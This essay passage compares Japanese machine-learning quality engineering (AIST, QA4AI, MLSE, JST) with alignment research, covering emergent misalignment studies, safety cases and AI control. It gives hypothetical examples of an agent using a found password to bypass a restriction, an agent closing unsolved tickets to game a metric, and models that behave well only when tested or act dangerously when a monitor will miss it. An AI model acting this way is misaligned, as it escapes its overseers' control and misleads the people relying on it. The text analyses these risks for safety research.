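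A frontier model may recognise a test and act differently, unlike an image network, which cannot detect whether a picture comes from a test or from a road. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, note that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Even in an image network, no repair is perfectly local, as the 40 broken images show. But the damage there is more wrong labels, which a large enough test set will reveal. Side effects in language models can be stranger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

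Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later confirmed and qualified the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where narrow training led to misalignment that was broad but uneven across their test questions. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, which would help explain why the change spread beyond the training task.

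*Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* is the most reassuring of these studies. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. However, the effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and the consistent cases were concentrated above 200 billion parameters, which makes the results less reassuring for frontier models.

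In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little further training could quickly realign a misaligned model. Most of this apparent recovery vanished when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, so a developer who relied on it would have mistaken what was mostly a change in length for a repair.

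Ishikawa's argument against "85% correct" also applies to measuring misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models can have the same overall rate of misalignment but be misaligned in entirely different ways. The study therefore tested eight open models, trained on 13 data sets, for eight separate kinds of bad behaviour, and compared them with models trained on harmless data.

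These experiments show that a developer who changes a language model for one task cannot limit the regression test to similar tasks. They do not show that a NeuRecover-style repair would misalign a language model. The researchers mostly trained on bad examples on purpose, and ordinary fine-tuning, unlike NeuRecover, is not limited to a few suspect weights chosen to protect existing behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends checking alignment at intermediate points in training. NeuRecover already depends on versions of the model saved at such points, so part of the engineers' routine would carry over.

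### What kind of failure to expect

MLSE's engineers started from the lack of a specification, and NeuRecover cites CACE on its first page, so it would be unfair to conclude that they trust specifications too much. When engineers can't write a complete specification, they write a risk table that lists the mistakes they most fear, and they accept that others will remain.

The main difference is in the failures each side expects. Ishikawa's team expected a network to be wrong about particular inputs, and expected a repair to make it wrong about some others. The team can count both kinds of error, and the count measures the same thing after the repair as before. Alignment researchers also prepare for training that changes a model's behavior in general, or teaches it to stop showing the signs that its developers look for. More test cases would not have helped Google if they had all relied on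 the model to mention its shortcuts, so someone also had to examine the solutions.

The engineers' expectation is reasonable for a camera that classifies road users, where the extra precautions would mostly waste money. The expectation becomes risky when a company applies the same routine to a language model and treats a falling count of known faults as enough.

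## Language-model guidelines and safety cases: where the two fields meet and miss each other

Japan's reliability engineers knew by 2024 that their existing guidance did not fit language models. In *AI品質マネジメント講座 LLM合宿 参加者募集* (2024) ("Call for Participants in the Language-Model Camp"), an invitation to spend two days planning a new guideline, AIST acknowledged that companies could not apply the methods in AIQM's fourth edition to generative models without changes. An AIST annex had already named two main difficulties: companies now built products on models that other firms had trained, and those models could reproduce their training data almost word for word.

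### New guidance from AIST and QA4AI

AIST published the new guideline in May 2025. Few firms in the world can train a frontier model, so AIST wrote the guideline mainly for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies can choose a model, write its instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict its access to other software. They usually cannot make the developer train the model differently, so AIST advises them to prefer developers who disclose how they manage quality.

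AIST chose which risks to cover from a list of 13 in the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues prepared for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It mostly passed over malicious use, since people who mean harm can ignore a voluntary guideline. The guideline concentrates on harms that a single system can cause, such as faulty functions, unfairness, and breaches of privacy or copyright. AIST discusses harms from AI's spread through society only in general terms, and it includes loss of control among them, along with job losses and environmental damage.

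That is an odd place for loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues had listed among malfunctions, together with faulty products and bias. If an office agent finds an employee's password and uses it to get past a restriction, one company's product has malfunctioned, and the company needs to deal with the problem long before it affects society.

AIST defines quality as how well a system meets its requirements, which helps explain the choice. It notes that engineers seldom treat harm as a quality problem when the system meets its requirements. AIST also limits the guideline to requirements that somebody has already settled. Suppose a company requires its support agent to close every ticket within a day, and the agent does so by closing tickets it has not solved. The agent meets the requirement but leaves customers worse off. An engineer can add a second requirement once somebody complains,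 but alignment researchers want to know what the agent will do before then, especially if the harm would be hard to undo.

Parts of the guideline would still help with a misbehaving agent, such as the requirement that operators be able to interrupt or stop the system. AIST also warns that a model may connect, even without an attacker, to an outside system nobody meant it to use, and classes this as a safety problem. But it left most of the work on agents to a later edition, while noting that the largest developers were already selling agents that could operate a computer or a browser. In March 2026 AIST extended the series to AI that handles several kinds of data, such as images and text, under a national project on AI safety.

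The 2025 guideline covers alignment in an appendix, mostly as a way to reduce hallucination, which is fluent but false output. Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know", though AIST warns that this may make the model less useful. AIST adds that a company must check for itself whether the developer's alignment suits its product. This advice is sound for improving answers, but a model could give better answers and still have learned an unwanted goal in training.

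QA4AI added its chapter on conversational AI in 2024, with criteria that include the quality of answers, factual accuracy and ethics. In a 2026 casebook from the AI Quality Management Initiative, Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI calls ethics extremely hard to quantify. He contrasts language models with sales forecasting and image classification, where engineers can use accuracy as the standard. A test of factual accuracy will catch a false answer but won't show whether it came from a mistake or from deception. The difference matters because a deceptive model may answer honestly whenever a prompt looks like a test.

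### Racing to keep up

Two months after the guideline came out, AIST's own researchers Yutaka Oiwa and Koichi Konishi said at a symposium on the safety of language models that it had come far too late. They said that engineers of ordinary software had at least ten years between seeing what a technology looked like and facing its problems on a large scale. For machine learning, they said, the gap was six or seven years, and engineers "just made it". They were certain that engineers would not be ready in time for future AI. They proposed to forecast the dangers of the next five to seven years and have a rough guideline ready when each technology arrives.

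Oiwa and Konishi wanted to return AI safety to science and engineering. They criticized people who predict that society could collapse as early as 2027 or 2030, saying that such people confuse risk with public fear and forecasting with science fiction, and tend to have the job title "Author". A forecaster's job title is no argument against the forecast, though, and AIST's plan depends on similar forecasts, because AIST can't draft a guideline for the AI of 2030 until someone predicts what that AI will be able to do.

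In an earlier version of the talk, Oiwa contrasted Japan, where people are fairly comfortable with human-like machines such as Astro Boy, with the West, where people grew up with the murderous computer HAL 9000. A few famous fictional machines are weak evidence, but the contrast may help explain which dangers each side considers worth studying.

Yoshiki Seo, who launched the AIQM project at AIST, has a more commercial aim. In November 2025 he said he wanted a "do this much and it's OK" standard so that companies can take risks with AI. A factory could use such a standard for an inspection camera, but the standard would give much less assurance about a model that can recognise the tests.

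The clearest sign of MLSE members' interests is where they speak. Ishikawa's public profile lists 20 talks between July 2024 and November 2025, including one at MLSE's 2024 summer camp. Most were at events on software testing, software engineering or system safety, and none was at an event devoted to alignment. The venues show which audiences he was addressing, but they are only a rough guide to what he said.

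The working group that MLSE's founder, Maruyama, proposed in October 2024 concerns searches whose objectives change along the way. The proposal shows his interest in discovery, but it would be a stretch to count it as alignment work. In ordinary optimisation, an engineer fixes the goal before the search starts. But a chemist looking for a stronger glue might come across a weak one that peels off cleanly and decide that this property is more useful. Maruyama planned to propose a framework for such searches and publish a reference work on it. In his project, people want the objective to change because they have learned something, whereas alignment researchers worry about a system that pursues an objective nobody chose.

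### One survey, separate compartments

In its February 2026 review of technologies against AI risk, JST's research-strategy centre covers machine learning engineering together with alignment and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors). JST calls MLSE the core academic community for machine learning engineering in Japan. The review's table of AI risks includes unsuitable subgoals and superintelligence.

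Inside the review, however, the three topics stay apart:

| Topic | Where JST puts it | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making a model's output ethical | Training on human ratings, filtering |
| Machine learning engineering | Quality of products that contain AI | Guidelines, testing, repair |
| Scalable oversight | Risks of a future society shared with AI agents | Using AI to help people supervise AI |

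In its discussion of scalable oversight, JST explains that once AI outperforms people at a task, they may be unable to judge whether the AI is right or is trying to deceive them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Another is to break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

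JST lists scalable oversight under "new perspectives" for research, but alignment researchers had proposed debate and this kind of task-splitting in 2018. JSSST founded MLSE the same year, so the two fields had coexisted for almost eight years by the time JST made its list.

The two fields come closest in what JST writes about agents. An agent splits a task into smaller ones and carries them out, so a badly chosen subtask could cause an accident. JST wants engineers to develop better tests and a "safety envelope", a monitor that checks the learned component's inputs and outputs and switches to a safe action, such as stopping, when something looks wrong. For a car, engineers can write many of the monitor's rules in advance, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle in front. But if an agent writes complicated software, the monitor has to check work that its designers may not fully understand,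 which is again the problem of scalable oversight. JST treats safety envelopes and scalable oversight as separate research tasks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up by the government in February 2024, would be a natural place to bring the two fields together. Its evaluation guide, published that September, suggests what developers and providers should evaluate, who should do it and when. AIST's comparison of the guide with its own guideline lists ten headings: harmful information, false information, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. None of them is loss of control or deception by the model. According to AIST, both documents concentrate on how a system may directly affect its end users.

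The institute's head, Akiko Murakami, said in a May 2025 lecture that the greatest risk of AI was being too afraid to use it, because cautious Japanese companies would become less competitive. She also said that the world's safety debate had split into the "ultra-practical" and the "ultra-abstract", and that only researchers could close the gap.

Few Japanese students learn to do that. In *Beyond Prompting*, Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) found from published course descriptions that Japanese universities tended to teach AI ethics and literacy, with less practice in technical safety evaluation than leading courses abroad. Their survey was illustrative, so it can't give a national figure. They also ran a seven-week course in which 35 students went from basic machine learning to alignment and planned evaluations of specific risks. Of the 19 students who answered a questionnaire, about four-fifths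 felt they had at least somewhat learned to reason about ethics and safety.

### Safety cases

The two fields share one tool, the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A very short one might read:

- **Claim:** During a three-month trial, the coding agent cannot delete the company's customer records.
- **Argument:** The agent works on a copy of the database, and its account has no access to the original.
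- **Evidence:** The account's permission settings, and a record of testers' failed attempts to reach the original through it.

A reviewer then looks for gaps. For example, the agent might find an employee's password in the files it works on, so the company would need evidence that those files contain no passwords.

Safety cases became well known after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to show in writing why each offshore installation was safe, and Britain made this law in 1992. The American standard UL 4600 (2020) applies the same principle to self-driving vehicles. As JST explains, the standard sets no numerical targets and makes the manufacturer responsible for explaining why the vehicle is safe, which leaves room for the technology to change. This is almost the opposite of the standard Seo wants, which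 would let companies know in advance how much is enough.

On the MLSE side, Ishikawa and Yutaka Matsuno published a paper in 2018 on keeping safety cases up to date for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour engineers can't fully predict. Frontier-AI researchers at the British government's AI safety institute and elsewhere began to publish safety-case templates only in 2024.

Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The coding-agent example, which relies on outside controls, would be familiar to MLSE's engineers. As models become more capable, the argument from inability fails first, and developers have to rely on the others.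 An argument from trustworthiness needs evidence about how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, which ordinary test results don't provide.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer writing a safety case for a model it wants to release is tempted to make the same assumption, so outside reviewers matter.

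The most ambitious kind of evidence would be a mathematical proof. Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, formal verification specialists who have spoken at MLSE events, co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) with Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The paper proposes combining a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

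For a valve controller in a chemical plant, the model could describe how pressure responds to the valve, and the specification could set a maximum pressure. JST describes a related Japanese project, led by Ichiro Hasuo, that extended a set of formal rules under which a self-driving car must not cause an accident itself.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the world as the model describes it. If the model assumes that the valve never sticks, and it does, the tank may burst even though the proof is correct. Engineers can test a model of a valve against the real one, but nobody has a comparable model of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect, including the people who read its answers. A precise definition of "harm" would be just as hard to write. Better automated provers would help with the verifier but would not solve either problem. The proposal therefore looks much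 more promising for narrow controllers than for frontier models as people now use them.

### Whether alignment needs its own methods

Commentators disagree about how much ordinary safety engineering can do for AI safety, though they are writing about the discipline in general, not MLSE. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and AI, argued in "Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems" (2023) that AI researchers had borrowed terms from her field and changed their meaning, in particular by treating a model that follows human intentions as safe. Safety engineers start from the harm a system could do in a defined setting, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its user intended. Khlaaf wants developers to define a system's operating conditions before they assess its risks.

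Khlaaf's argument supports AIST's decision to assess finished products instead of general-purpose models. It also raises a problem for companies that sell a model for almost any use, since they can hardly describe its operating conditions. But her point about terminology does not solve the alignment researchers' problem, because defining the setting does not reveal whether the model is pursuing an unintended goal.

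"AI Safety for Everyone" (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes a more conciliatory case. It surveys mostly peer-reviewed research and finds a great deal of work on practical problems such as robustness and interpretability. It concludes that AI safety naturally extends older kinds of technical safety, and that tying it too closely to human extinction may put off researchers who could contribute. MLSE's members are a good example of such researchers. The survey shows that the fields overlap, but a count of existing research cannot show whether the older methods are enough for a system that hides what it is doing.

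Some alignment researchers design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be deceptive. "AI Control" (2023), by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, tested ways to get useful code from GPT-4 even if it might be trying to slip in hidden flaws. To catch such flaws, they used a weaker model that they trusted more and a limited amount of human checking. This resembles a safety envelope, except that the designers must expect the component to work against the monitor.

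How much a monitor reduces risk depends on whether its failures are independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the agent acts dangerously just as often, but only when it can tell that the monitor will miss the action, a dangerous action gets through once in 1,000 tasks, the same rate as with no monitor.

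Safety engineers already check whether failures are independent, for example whether one flood could disable both a pump and its backup. They have not usually had to consider a source of failure that can detect when a safeguard is out of service, as a misaligned language model might.
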